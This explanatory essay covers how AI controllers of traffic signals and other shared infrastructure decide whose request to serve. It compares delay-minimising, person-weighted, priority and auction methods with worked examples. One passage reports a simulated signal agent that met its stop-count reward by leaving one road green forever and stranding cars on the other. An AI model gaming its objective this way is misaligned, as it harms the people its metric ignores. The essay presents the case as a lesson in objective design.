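# AI agents in control of shared public infrastructure, and whom they should serve

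## What it means for an AI to run shared infrastructure

Shared infrastructure consists of systems that many people depend on at once and that no single user controls. Examples include traffic signals, the electricity grid and the radio spectrum, the range of frequencies over which phones, broadcasters and aircraft transmit. For decades engineers ran these systems with fixed schedules, simple automatic rules and staff in control rooms. AI software is now taking over part of the job, and it has gone furthest on the roads. It already controls the lights at 62 intersections in Beijing, according to *北京のクラウド制御型信号機、最適な信号時間をスマートに算出* (2026), an article from 人民網日本語版, the Japanese-language service of the Chinese newspaper *People's Daily*.

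Grid companies are moving more slowly. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported that the US Energy Department funds AI tools that would help grid staff in real time. Utilities use AI for tasks such as forecasting demand and choosing which equipment to maintain first. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) found that uneven results, and results that nobody can audit, keep them from going much further.

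Traffic signals, power grids and radio spectrum all involve limited capacity and users who get in each other's way. An intersection can pass only so many vehicles an hour, a power line overheats above a certain load, and two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place garble each other. Somebody has to decide how the capacity is used, and the decision binds everyone, including people who never asked to use it. A grid dispatcher decides how much each power plant should generate so that supply matches demand and no line is overloaded, and in an emergency decides which districts lose power. A spectrum coordinator decides who may transmit on which frequency, where, when and how strongly.

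This becomes contentious only when granting one request makes other people wait. When there is capacity to spare, as at three in the morning, a signal can turn green for a lone car without delaying anyone.

### How a signal divides time

The argument uses four terms from signal engineering. A *phase* is a set of movements that can have green at the same time, such as both directions of the main road going straight. A *cycle* is one complete run through the phases. The *split* is the part of the cycle that a phase gets. In National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual*, an American handbook for practitioners, the split includes the yellow and the short all-red pause as well as the green. The *offset* sets the timing of one signal relative to its neighbours. If cars need 30 seconds to drive from one signal to the next, starting the second green 30 seconds after the first lets a whole group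 through without stopping.

The split has the largest effect on who waits. 人民網日本語版 gives the example of two roads that cross at a signal with a 100-second cycle. When the roads carry equal traffic, each gets 50 seconds of green. When one road carries eight cars for every two on the other, the busier road gets 80 seconds and the other gets 20, which the article describes as the most efficient setting.

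With equal greens, the average car on either road waits 12.5 seconds, if we ignore the yellow and assume that cars arrive evenly and that a queue clears the moment its light turns green. After the change, the average wait is 2 seconds on the busy road and 32 on the quiet one. Four cars in five are on the busy road, so the average over all cars drops from 12.5 seconds to 8, the lowest any split can achieve. An engineer who only wants traffic to flow has also decided, perhaps without noticing, that people on the quiet road should wait more than twice as long as before.

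Traffic signals differ in how much they respond to traffic. A pre-timed signal repeats the same green times regardless of traffic. An actuated signal lengthens, shortens or skips phases according to what its detectors pick up. *Adaptive signal control* continuously adjusts the timing to measured traffic. A car passing over a detector or a pedestrian pressing a crossing button places a call, which the handbook defines as "a request for service".

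If somebody on a conflicting movement is waiting, a setting known as the maximum green eventually ends the phase, even if more cars are still coming. According to the *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, an older guide from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), this setting limits the delay to everyone else and guards against a broken detector that keeps calling for green. Traffic signals therefore included a judgement about how long one group may delay another long before anyone put AI in them.

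### Software that grants and software that asks

An *infrastructure agent* is software that senses demand and directly controls a shared resource, such as a signal, a power flow or a radio channel. A *user agent* requests or buys the resource on behalf of one person or company. The *operator* is the body, usually a public one, that owns or runs the infrastructure and is accountable for it.

In a 2025 column for Traffic Technology Today, Nick Reed, who heads the consultancy Reed Mobility, described how road authorities' AI and drivers' navigation apps conflict. Authorities use AI to improve the whole network, for fairness and air quality as well as speed, while a navigation app looks for the best route for one driver. The app may send people down residential streets not designed for through traffic, and when the city's system adjusts, the traffic shifts again. Reed proposes that authorities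 and navigation companies share data and objectives. That would help both anticipate changes in traffic, but it would not settle who should go first when two drivers want the same green light.

User agents also change what a request can contain. A detector can signal only that something is waiting, while a user agent can add that its passenger is late or ill, or would pay 40 cents to go now. A *request* here means any message asking for the resource, with or without a payment or a claim of urgency. The infrastructure agent cannot avoid answering a request, because leaving the light as it is is also a decision.

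The same company can advise both drivers and the police who manage the traffic signals. In Beijing, the navigation firm Amap tells drivers through its app when a green light ahead has been extended by 10 seconds, and it also proposes signal timings to the city's traffic police.

### Aligned with whom

Researchers use the word *alignment* for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue, but the word doesn't specify which people. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of alignment. An AI system has *direct alignment* when its goals match those of its operator, regardless of the effects on anyone else. It has *social alignment* when its goals match those of society more broadly, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to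 them and are not compensated.

The difference between serving a user and serving society is easy to see when a navigation app saves its driver two minutes by using a quiet street and adds traffic for the people who live there. It is harder to see with an infrastructure agent, because its operator already claims to act for the public. An agent that runs a city's traffic lights may do what the city wants and still not be socially aligned.

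For that to be true, Korinek and Balwit argue, society would need a complete ranking of all the choices the system might face, and would itself have to create, operate and fully control the system. A city traffic department meets neither condition. It answers to the city's voters, but commuters from the next town sit at the same red lights. It may also be wrong about what residents want. Korinek and Balwit warn that even a perfectly well-meaning operator becomes a kind of dictator once it misjudges society's preferences, and that the risk is serious where no democratic process can correct the mistake.

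A small simulation shows how much an agent's behavior depends on its *objective*, the quantity its designers build it to maximize or minimize. *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) describes a crossing where the designers want low emissions. Vehicles emit most when they pull away from a standstill, so the designers reward the agent for keeping the number of stops down. The agent has only two actions, green for one road or green for the other. In training, it learned to leave one road on green permanently. This kept the number of stops low because cars on that road never stopped, while each car on the other road stopped once and never moved again.

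An ordinary limit on green time would have prevented this, but the case helps distinguish the two kinds of alignment because the same light can fail in either way. If the designers did not want this result, they gave the agent too narrow a goal, which is a failure of direct alignment. If they see the queue on the red side and accept it, the agent is doing what they want in a way that harms other people, which is a failure of social alignment.

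An infrastructure agent raises two questions. One is whether it does what its operator wants. The other is what the operator ought to want, and in particular how far the agent should grant one user's request when that makes everyone else wait. The second question comes up on any school morning. In *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, written ahead of a trial in Moreton Bay, Queensland, Mirjalili (2026) imagines cars lining up, a bus full of children, a cyclist and pupils on foot at one intersection at 8:30, and asks whose time matters most.

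### One green, four claimants

An invented example makes the disagreement exact. A signal has one 20-second green to give, and four claimants want it.

| Claimant | Vehicles | People | Total bid | Wait so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cars on the main road, one person in each, each bidding 10 cents | 8 | 8 | 80 cents | 10 seconds |
| B: a late bus | 1 | 30 | none | 30 seconds |
| C: a car in the turning lane | 1 | 1 | 100 cents | 20 seconds |
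| D: a person on foot | 0 | 1 | none | 90 seconds |

Twenty seconds of green is about right for the main road. A rule of thumb in the FHWA guide allows 3 seconds for a queue plus 2 for each car in a lane, so eight cars in one lane need 19. The single car at C would need only 5, and a real signal would cut its green short. A real signal might also let D cross alongside parallel traffic, as pedestrians usually do. The example rules out both by assuming that the four paths conflict and that one claimant gets the whole green. It also assumes that every figure in the table is true.

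If the AI counts vehicles, A goes next, by eight to one. If it counts people, the bus goes next by a wide margin. If it adds up the bids, C goes next, because its 100 cents is more than the 80 from the main road. If it goes by the longest wait, the next to go is the pedestrian, who has waited a minute and a half.

Some of these results would change more easily than others. If each driver on the main road had bid 13 cents instead of 10, their bids would have totaled 104 cents and they would have outbid C. On a count of people, the bus would need to lose 23 of its 30 passengers before A overtook it. On a count of vehicles, D could not win however many people were waiting, because people on foot are not counted, and they could wait all day while cars kept coming.

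The four counts also require different information. A detector in the road can supply the number of vehicles, and a push button can record when D's wait began. An ordinary detector cannot count the people on a bus, so the bus or the bus company has to send that number. Bids have to come from somebody's software.

Economists call a formula that scores outcomes by how they affect everybody a social welfare function. Korinek and Balwit contrast the utilitarian function, which adds up everyone's wellbeing with equal weight, with the maximin function, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which counts only the wellbeing of the worst-off person. If wellbeing here means time not spent waiting, the utilitarian function favours the bus and the maximin function favours D. Choosing by total bid is close to a special case of the utilitarian function, in which a cent counts the same whoever spends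 it. C's driver may be in a real hurry or may just have more money than the others, and the total bid is the same either way.

Residents could not reliably settle these priorities by voting. Suppose one resident ranks the main road first, then the bus, then the walker. Another ranks the bus first, then the walker, then the main road, and a third ranks the walker first, then the main road, then the bus. Two of the three prefer the main road to the bus, two prefer the bus to the walker, and two prefer the walker to the main road, so every option loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any method of combining people's rankings that meets a few reasonable-sounding conditions will sometimes fail to produce a consistent ranking, unless one person dictates the result.

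Korinek and Balwit do not conclude from this that social alignment is hopeless. People agree on a good part of the ranking, and an AI system can follow that part. Hardly anyone would hesitate to give priority to an ambulance with a patient on board at the same intersection. But they call a system socially misaligned only when it goes against a preference that society generally shares. Society has no such preference among A, B, C and D, so a signal could pick any of the four without being socially misaligned. Somebody still has to decide which one it should pick, and Korinek and Balwit regard that as a central job of governance.

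There are four main proposals for how an AI that controls traffic lights should decide who goes first. It could minimize total delay. It could give the green to whoever values it most, measured by what they will pay. It could give everyone the same number of credits, which they spend to go first and earn back by giving way. Or it could follow an order of priority that a public authority sets in advance, such as ambulances, then buses, then cars.

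## The case for minimising total delay

Minimising everyone's total waiting time is the proposal closest to how city signals already work. Its supporters argue that because the road belongs to everyone, a second lost at a red light counts the same whoever loses it. They conclude that the controller should choose the timing that loses the fewest seconds in total and give no special treatment to a driver who sends a request.

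Two arguments support minimising total delay as fair as well as efficient. One is the utilitarian view described earlier, which *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), a paper on fairness in signal control, counts among four widespread notions of fairness. The other comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who asked which rule people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone. In the earlier example of a busy road crossing a quiet one, someone equally likely to be in any car would pick the 80/20 split because it has the shorter average wait. The argument is weaker for a person who lives on the quiet road and starts every trip there, though that person also drives on busy roads elsewhere and gains from the same rule.

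Minimising total delay is also practical. A detector can count cars, so the controller doesn't have to rely on anything a driver's software reports.

The standard definition of delay is the total time vehicles actually take minus the total time they would have taken at free-flow speed (Chen, 2025, *Rethinking the Design of Human-Centric AI Systems for Deployment in Transportation*, doctoral thesis, Carnegie Mellon University). Ten cars that lose 30 seconds each make 300 vehicle-seconds of delay. Most controllers can't measure this directly, and control methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

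### SCOOT and SCATS: small corrections to a cycle

SCOOT, a British system, and SCATS, an Australian one, together run traffic signals in several hundred cities. Hunt, Robertson and colleagues introduced the British system in *SCOOT*, when most coordinated signals followed fixed plans for average conditions. Their system instead changed the timings often and by small amounts, always towards whatever a computer predicted would minimise congestion. According to PIARC's *Urban Traffic Control*, a manual from the World Road Association, SCOOT typically tries to reduce the sum of average queue length and the number of stops.

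The companies behind the two systems keep the exact workings secret. Riehl and colleagues used documentation and earlier studies to reconstruct the core the systems share, and the steps below follow their version.

The central measurement is the *degree of saturation*, the share of a green that traffic actually used. A detector at the stop line records how long it lay uncovered while the light was green. Some of that time is just the normal gap between moving cars, so the software subtracts a standard gap for each car that passed:

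wasted green = uncovered time − (cars passed × standard gap)

degree of saturation = (green time − wasted green) ÷ green time

Suppose a green lasts 40 seconds, the detector is uncovered for 26 of them, 16 cars pass and the standard gap is 1 second per car. The wasted green is 26 − 16, or 10 seconds, so the degree of saturation is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75.

Three routines use this number or the vehicle counts. The first changes the green split after every cycle. It takes the most saturated lane of each phase and gives more green to the phase with the higher figure:

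new green = old green + λ₁ × (highest saturation − lowest saturation)

A maximum green time caps the result, and the other phase gets the rest of the cycle. The factor λ₁ sets how strongly the signal reacts. If λ₁ is 10 seconds and the two phases are at 0.95 and 0.65, the busier phase gains 3 seconds of green. When the busiest lane has only a few cars, the routine does not change the timing.

The second routine runs every fifth cycle and sets a single cycle length for all the intersections. It aims to keep the saturation of the network's most saturated lane near 0.9. If that lane's saturation is above 0.925, the cycle gets longer by λ₂ × (saturation − 0.925). If it is below 0.875, the cycle gets shorter by λ₂ × (0.875 − saturation). Between the two thresholds the cycle length stays the same, which keeps it from oscillating around the target. Upper and lower limits apply here as well.

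Longer traffic-light cycles help a crowded network because every change of phase wastes a few seconds. If two phases each lose 5 seconds to yellow and all-red, a 60-second cycle loses a sixth of its time and a 120-second cycle loses a twelfth. But longer cycles also mean longer waits for anyone who arrives just after the light turns red, and for pedestrians who need only a short gap to cross.

The third routine sets the offsets. It counts vehicles per lane in each district and starts from the most crowded one, provided that its lead over the next district is large enough. If that district is at the upstream end, the first signal gets an offset of zero and each later signal follows by the travel time from its neighbour:

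offset = previous signal's offset + λ₃ × travel time between them

With λ₃ at 1 and travel times of 30 and 20 seconds, the first three offsets are 0, 30 and 50 seconds.

None of these three steps calculates anyone's delay. In this version, the objective enters through the factors, which Riehl and colleagues tuned by running a traffic simulation repeatedly until average delay was as low as they could get it. A phase that already has plenty of green tends to waste some of it, so its saturation falls and the next correction favours the other road. Riehl and colleagues think this feedback protects side roads from the worst neglect, although nobody designed it for fairness.

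### Surtrac: a timetable for clusters of cars

Surtrac comes much closer to minimising delay itself. A team at Carnegie Mellon installed it at nine intersections in the East Liberty district of Pittsburgh in June 2012. *Coping with Real-World Challenges in Real-Time Urban Traffic Control* (Xie, Smith and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system works.

Video detectors count cars as they approach and again at the stop line. The software groups cars that are close together into a cluster and stores how many vehicles each cluster has, when it will arrive and when it will have left. It treats the intersection like a machine that can handle one job at a time, with each cluster as a job, and looks for the order that causes the least total delay to all vehicles. Clusters on the same road have to stay in order. The software keeps revising the plan as new cars come into view.

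Suppose a traffic signal is green for the main road. Two cars are waiting on the side road and need 4 seconds to clear. Eight cars will arrive on the main road in 6 seconds and need 16 seconds to clear. Each change of phase takes 5 seconds. If the signal switches now, the two side-road cars wait 5 seconds each, and the main road gets its green back after 14 seconds, so the eight cars wait 8 seconds each. The total delay is 10 + 64 = 74 vehicle-seconds. If the signal holds the main road's green until the eight cars have cleared, they don't wait at all and the two side-road cars wait 27 seconds each. The total is then 54 vehicle-seconds, so holding is better. If the eight cars were 12 seconds away, switching would be better, with a total delay of 26 vehicle-seconds compared with 66 for holding.

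The right decision at an intersection depends on traffic that its own detectors may not have picked up yet. In Surtrac, each intersection uses its own plan and recent turning proportions to forecast which cars it is about to release, and sends that forecast to its neighbours. Each neighbour treats those cars as arrivals and passes on its own forecast in turn, so information travels several intersections ahead without a central computer. Surtrac also needed two corrections for closely spaced streets. One switches the signal early when a queue is about to back up into the previous intersection, and the other steadies neighbouring plans that keep changing in response to each other.

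The basic schedule counts only vehicles. After the system had run for a year, Xie and colleagues were working on changes to account for buses that block a lane at their stop and pedestrians who were waiting too long.

### Max-pressure: compare the queues on both sides

Max-pressure needs no forecast. Tassiulas and Ephremides developed it in the early 1990s to choose which links in a radio network should transmit, and about twenty years later Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, and separately Varaiya, applied it to traffic signals. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three steps that a max-pressure signal repeats every few seconds.

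It first gives each movement a weight, which is the number of vehicles waiting to make the movement minus the number already on the road ahead. That second number is an average over the queues ahead, weighted by the share of drivers who will join each one:

weight = queue here − sum of (share turning into each queue ahead × length of that queue)

It then calculates each phase's pressure by multiplying each movement's weight by its saturation flow (the rate at which cars can pass on green) and adding the results. It gives the green to the phase with the highest pressure.

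Suppose ten cars wait on a main road that can release one car a second. A quarter of them will turn left into a queue of 4, half will go straight on into a queue of 12, and a quarter will turn right into a queue of 4. The average queue ahead, weighted by these shares, is 1 + 6 + 1 = 8. Subtracting that from the ten waiting cars gives a weight of 2, and multiplying by the release rate gives a pressure of 2 × 1 = 2. Five cars wait on a side road that releases one car every two seconds, with no queue ahead. Their pressure is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so they go first. The main road has twice as many cars waiting, but they would only join other queues. If the road ahead were empty, the main road's pressure would be 10.

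Max-pressure became popular because of a theorem. A demand is feasible if some way of running the signals could keep up with it, with a little to spare. For every feasible demand, max-pressure keeps the average number of vehicles in the network below a fixed bound, without knowing what the demand is. The proof tracks the sum of the squared queue lengths. Taking one car from a queue of ten lowers that sum by 19 (100 minus 81), while taking one from a queue of two lowers it by only 3, so shortening the long queues lowers it most. If X is the total number of vehicles, the expected change in the sum over one step is at most k − εX, where k and ε are positive constants, so the sum tends to fall once X exceeds k/ε. The inequality also implies that the long-run average of X cannot exceed k/ε.

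That result is strong on capacity but weaker on delay than it looks. Levin (2023), in *Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Timing*, points out that the theorem does not cover demand beyond what the network can carry, which is the situation in a bad rush hour. The original proof also assumes that roads have unlimited room for queues. Li and Jabari later proved a version with limited room on the roads inside the network, but it still assumes unlimited room at the edges. The theorem also only bounds the queues, and a network could stay within that bound with far more waiting than necessary.

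Queues and delay are directly connected. *A Novel Max Pressure Algorithm Based on Traffic Delay* (2022) proves that, in a model where cars either stand still or drive at full speed, the delay added in one time step equals the number of stopped vehicles. For example, ten cars standing for a second add ten vehicle-seconds. A controller that keeps standing queues short at every moment therefore keeps total delay down. The paper's algorithm uses delay instead of queue length in its weights.

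### Reinforcement learning: the objective as a reward

Engineers wrote the rules in the methods described so far, but in reinforcement learning the software finds its own rule by trial and error, almost always in a simulation. In Chen's description, the *state* is the information the agent receives about the intersection at each step, the *action* is what it does to the signal, and the *reward* is a number it receives afterwards. Over many simulated hours, the agent adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward over time.

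Chen reports counts from Noaeen and colleagues' review of 160 papers on such signals. The most common item in the state is the queue length in each lane (38%), followed by the current phase (11%). In 62% of papers, the action is to choose the next phase, how long it lasts, or both. The reward uses queue lengths in 30% of papers, vehicle delay in 13%, waiting time in 9%, vehicle counts in 6% and throughput in 4%.

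An agent that maximised only the next reward would choose badly, so the sum it maximises includes later rewards at a discount. Suppose the reward is minus the number of queued cars and each later step counts for 90% of the one before. Clearing a side street now gives queues of 10, 4 and 4 over three steps, while leaving it gives 6, 8 and 10. The discounted totals are −16.8 and −21.3, so the agent should clear the street now, even though the first queue is longer. To learn which action is better, it keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action.

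The state and the reward limit what the agent can learn to optimise. A queue-length reward is the same whether the cars at the front have waited ten seconds or five minutes, and whether they hold one person or four. Chen notes that most of the training simulations treat every vehicle as a passenger car, and many leave out pedestrians. An agent trained without pedestrians gets no reward for letting anyone walk across. The emissions-saving signal described earlier, which kept one road permanently on green, had a similar gap in its reward. Some researchers give extra weight to pedestrians, buses or ambulances, but someone has to choose those weights.

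### Whose seconds go into the sum

All of these methods can minimise something other than vehicle delay with fairly small changes. The choice of what to minimise can decide which of the four claimants from the earlier example gets the 20-second green, while the other three wait 20 seconds longer.

| Green goes to | Added wait, counting vehicles | Added wait, counting people |
|---|---|---|
| A: eight cars on the main road | 40 vehicle-seconds | 640 person-seconds |
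| B: bus with 30 people | 180 vehicle-seconds | 200 person-seconds |
| C: car in the turning lane | 180 vehicle-seconds | 780 person-seconds |
| D: person on foot | 200 vehicle-seconds | 780 person-seconds |

Minimising vehicle delay leads to A and minimising person delay leads to B, as with the simple counts. Either can be defended as treating everyone alike, but minimising person delay is easier to defend if the principle is that the road belongs to people. It is hard to see why thirty passengers should count as one because they share a vehicle.

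*OCC-MP* (Ahmed, Liu and Gayah, 2024) adapts max-pressure signal control to account for the number of people in each vehicle. The original method could favour five cars with one person each over a bus with fifty on board. The new version multiplies each movement's weight by the average number of people per vehicle in its queue, and sets negative weights to zero. In the paper's example, five single-occupant cars wait on one road, while a bus with 20 people and two cars with 2 people each wait on the other. Each queue has two vehicles on the road ahead, which are subtracted from the number waiting, so the ordinary weights are 5 − 2 = 3 for the cars and 3 − 2 = 1 for the road with the bus. The second road averages 24 ÷ 3 = 8 people per vehicle, so its new weight is 8 × 1 = 8, while the first stays at 3, and the road with the bus goes first.

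OCC-MP counts people in the waiting queue but vehicles on the road ahead. The vehicle count is used to measure free space, and a full bus takes up no more space than an empty one. When the road ahead is clear, the weight is the number of people waiting, which is 8 for A, 30 for B and 1 for C. D has no weight because OCC-MP counts only people in vehicles, and D is on foot.

Ahmed and colleagues tested OCC-MP in a simulated grid of 64 intersections, against ordinary max-pressure and a strict rule that always lets a waiting bus go. Compared with ordinary max-pressure, OCC-MP cut bus travel times by an average of 14.5% when buses were well filled and 7.5% when they weren't, while car travel times rose by 0.4% to 2.6%. The strict bus rule cut bus times by about 30%, but car times rose by 3.5% to 26%, and in one scenario total passenger time rose by 21%. Strict bus priority can therefore waste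 more of people's time than it saves, including when the bus is nearly empty.

The gain in total passenger time from OCC-MP was small, though, at most 3.6%, and two of the eight scenarios showed none. Changing the objective had much more effect on who waited than on total waiting time. The method also needs more information, because it has to estimate how many people are in each vehicle. Many buses already have automatic passenger counters. For cars, the researchers either assumed an average of 1.5 people or supposed that connected cars would report their own numbers, which a driver's software could falsify.

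Other designs adjust the weights further. *Transit-MP* (2025) also weights by passengers, but gives a bus no weight while it is standing at a stop before the intersection, since a green would be wasted on it. Green-Pressure, which Al Asif and colleagues include in their review, weights vehicles by type to reduce emissions. Trucks and buses get much larger weights than cars, and its designers noted the awkward result that dirtier vehicles get better service. Liu and colleagues include pedestrians in the formula, at a reduced weight. Version 7 of SCOOT, a commercial system, can set the length of the green man by the number of people crossing, according to TRL Software's *SCOOT® Version History*.

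### One very long wait

The main objection to minimising total delay is that it ignores how the waiting is distributed. The total is the same whether ten people wait 10 seconds each or one person waits 100 seconds, but nearly everyone would say that the second case is worse for the person who waits 100 seconds.

In the extreme case, which *Transit-MP* calls *queue starvation*, a movement has vehicles waiting but never gets a green light again. Suppose a single car waits on a side road where nobody else is coming, and the main road has eight cars every time the controller compares the two. A controller that only counts cars will always choose the main road. The max-pressure theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees that queues stay bounded, and a queue of one car is bounded even if the car never leaves. In practice, the risk is greatest on roads with little traffic, because a longer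 queue would eventually get a green light.

Supporters have two replies, the simpler of which is a hard limit on red time. Ordinary signals already have a maximum green, and engineers can add a maximum red to any of the methods above. Robbennolt and colleagues let max-pressure choose freely until a phase has gone unserved for a set number of steps, and then force it on. Xu and colleagues do the same for crosswalks. But limits restrict the controller's choices, and simulations generally show the lowest average delay when it can pick phases in any order. In the crosswalk design, a shorter limit reduced pedestrians' waiting but delayed cars and reduced the number that got through.

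The other reply is to put waiting time into the weights. Liu and Gayah replaced the queue with the total delay that its cars have built up since they entered the road. If the eight cars on the main road have each waited 5 seconds, their total is 40 seconds. The lone car's delay exceeds that after 40 seconds and it gets its green, assuming both roads can release cars at the same rate and are clear ahead. Nobody has proved that the theorem's guarantee holds for this version. FairSCOSCA applies the same idea to the SCOOT and SCATS split routine. It subtracts a penalty from the busier phase's extra green that grows exponentially with the waiting time built up on the opposing roads. In Riehl and colleagues' simulations, this didn't reduce efficiency.

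Both replies give up part of the position, since minimising total delay alone provides no reason to limit anyone's wait or to count the hundredth second of waiting more than the first. The limit still protects anyone who has waited long enough, whoever they are and without their having to ask, which is probably the part of the position that matters most to its supporters.

### Seconds that matter more

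Limits on red don't account for urgency. Total delay counts each second equally, whether a driver is late for an operation or going out to buy paint. Waiting-time terms don't fix this, because they measure how long somebody has waited, not how much the wait matters to them. In the earlier example, C's driver outbid the eight drivers on the main road combined. If those bids are honest, a controller that minimises vehicle delay saves the most seconds but gives the green to the group that values it less.

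The best defence of minimising total delay applies when the controller has no information about which trips are urgent. If urgent trips are equally common among travellers on every road into an intersection, the road with the most people probably has the most urgent trips. Counting everyone's delay equally is then the best available guess, and it gives nobody a reason to exaggerate their urgency. Supporters can also make a separate rule for ambulances, which are easy to recognise and few in number.

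The defence of counting every driver's delay equally fails where urgency depends on the road, as on the approach to a hospital, and it is weaker whenever a controller could easily find out who is in a hurry. How much is lost by counting delays equally depends on how much urgency varies between drivers, which road detectors can't measure.

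## The case for serving the highest bidder

Supporters of bidding point out that only the traveller knows how urgent a trip is. If the AI controlling a traffic signal asked someone late for a flight and someone out shopping how urgent their trips were, both could answer "very". If they had to pay for priority, the shopper would usually keep the money and wait. The controller would then have information that cameras can't provide, and could give the green light to whoever would lose most by waiting.

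Charging for priority makes it expensive for drivers to exaggerate how urgent their trips are. In *Pay for intersection priority*, Lin and Jabari (2020) describe a system in which drivers can claim urgency for free. Those who exaggerate go first, honest drivers lose out and stop taking part, and the system soon works no better than an ordinary signal. Lin and Jabari compare this to the economist George Akerlof's market for "lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones.

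A bid is supposed to reveal a traveller's *value of time*, the amount they would pay to save a given amount of time. In the example of the four claimants, each main-road driver bids 10 cents to avoid another 20 seconds at the light, or $18 an hour. The driver in the turning lane bids 100 cents for the same 20 seconds, or $180 an hour. Giving the green to the turning lane (C) instead of the main road (A) adds 140 vehicle-seconds of delay, but it saves time worth 100 cents instead of 80. On this view, a controller that minimises person delay is running an auction in which it enters the same bid for everybody. If everyone's time were worth the same, the two rules would agree, and the bus would win under both.

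### Calling ahead for a slot

An auction needs something definite to sell. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, provided it by replacing traffic-light phases with a right to cross granted to vehicles. They imagined a city of self-driving cars in which a driver agent runs each car and an infrastructure agent, the *intersection manager*, controls each junction and grants this right.

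As a car approaches, its driver agent sends a request with the car's arrival time, speed, size and ability to brake and accelerate. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles, simulates the car's path across them, and checks whether another car has reserved any of those tiles for the same moment. If not, it confirms the reservation. Otherwise it rejects the request and may make a counter-offer. The car then slows down and its agent sends another request. No car may enter without a reservation.

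In simulation, the reservation system added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip with one lane in each direction, even in the heaviest traffic tested, which put every traffic light in the comparison past its capacity. With three lanes in each direction and cars turning, its average delay peaked at about 0.35 seconds. The lights in the comparison ran fixed cycles of 10, 30 or 50 seconds, so the gain over a good adaptive signal would be smaller. Most of the gain also depends on computers driving the cars, because human drivers could not follow such instructions.

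Dresner and Stone's manager grants reservations on a first-come, first-served basis. This is simple and fair in the way a queue is, but it can waste the junction's capacity. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (Vasirani and Ossowski, 2012) describes a car whose path crosses those of many others, whose paths do not cross each other. If that car asks first, all the others have to wait for it, when they could have gone together while it alone waited.

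Arrival order also ignores urgency, except in emergencies. Dresner and Stone let an ambulance mark its request as an emergency, and the manager then grants reservations only to cars in the ambulance's lane, which clears the way ahead of it. They note that ordinary cars could abuse the mark, and suggest a cryptographic key to prevent this. A city can issue such keys to ambulances but not to every passenger who is late for a flight, and bidding is meant to cover those passengers.

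### An auction for squares of road

Vasirani and Ossowski kept the reservations and added a price to each request. Their manager sells the use of each square of the junction at each moment. A car that wins three of the four squares it needs cannot cross, so it bids for the whole set at once, in what economists call a *combinatorial auction*. The manager collects bids for one second and looks for the combination of compatible requests with the highest total bid.

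Suppose a left-turning car bids 100 cents. Three oncoming cars, which conflict with it but not with each other, bid 40, 30 and 20 cents, for a total of 90. The left-turning car goes and the others wait. If the car that bid 20 had bid 40, the three would have gone together. With up to 80 bids, checking every combination would take too long, so the manager runs a partly random search for one second. In heavy traffic, this search had a 96% chance of finding a combination worth at least 95% of the best one found by a search a hundred times longer.

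Vasirani and Ossowski simulated a single junction for 30 minutes, with between 29 and 832 cars. Most drivers bid around 100 cents. The researchers added drivers with between 10 and 10,000 cents to spend and measured how long each waited. High bidders usually had about 30% less delay than low bidders. Above 1,000 cents, extra money barely reduced delay, because a high bidder still gets stuck behind slower cars.

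Everyone else waited longer as a result. In light traffic the auction and arrival order produced about the same average delay, but in heavy traffic the auction's average was clearly higher, and it rejected up to four times as many requests. One high bid can beat several smaller ones from vehicles that could all have gone at once, as the left-turner's did. Selling priority therefore adds the most delay at rush hour, when people would most want to buy it. A supporter of bidding can fairly reply that average delay is the wrong measure for a system meant to save the most valuable time.

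Vasirani and Ossowski then tried to win back the lost time by steering traffic across a whole network. Each manager sets a *reserve price*, the least it will accept, and adjusts it as demand changes:

new price = old price + old price × (demand − supply) ÷ supply

If a road can supply 20 crossings and 25 drivers want one, a price of 8 cents rises to 10. If only 15 want one, it falls to 6. The price has to start above zero, since a percentage increase on zero is zero. Drivers see the prices and choose between faster and cheaper routes. The manager sets the road's supply at half the density at which traffic flows best, so prices start to rise well before the road clogs.

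*Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies* (Santos, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of a simulation modelled on Madrid's main roads. Average travel times were shorter under the priced system than under arrival order, especially in heavier traffic, and drivers who spent more still waited less. But drivers under arrival order took the route that would be fastest on empty roads, while drivers in the priced system could tell from the prices which roads were crowded. A good navigation app might have delivered part of the gain without charging drivers.

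### Paying what the others lose

Drivers are unlikely to want to bid by hand at every intersection, so Carlino, Boyles and Stone, in *Auction-based autonomous intersection management*, gave each driver a *wallet agent* that bids automatically from the driver's budget. Their general-purpose version divides the money left by the number of intersections left on the route. With 120 cents and 12 intersections to go, it bids 10 cents, and if it spends nothing at the first six, it bids 20 cents at the seventh. Another version always bids a fixed amount, which could be set very high for an ambulance, and a third never bids.

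Carlino and colleagues' auction also works at stop signs and at ordinary signals, where drivers bid for a phase and the manager adds up the bids behind each one. The phase with the highest total wins. It is a *second-price auction*, so the winning side pays the runner-up's total instead of its own. Drivers who share the winning phase split that price in proportion to their bids.

Of the four claimants, C wins with a bid of 100 cents and pays 80, the total bid from the main road. That payment equals the cost C imposes on the others. Without C, the main road would win this round, and its eight drivers would save time they value at 80 cents. The bus and the pedestrian wait in either case, so C's win does not affect them. If the main-road drivers had won by bidding 13 cents each, they would have paid C's 100 cents between them, or 12.5 cents each.

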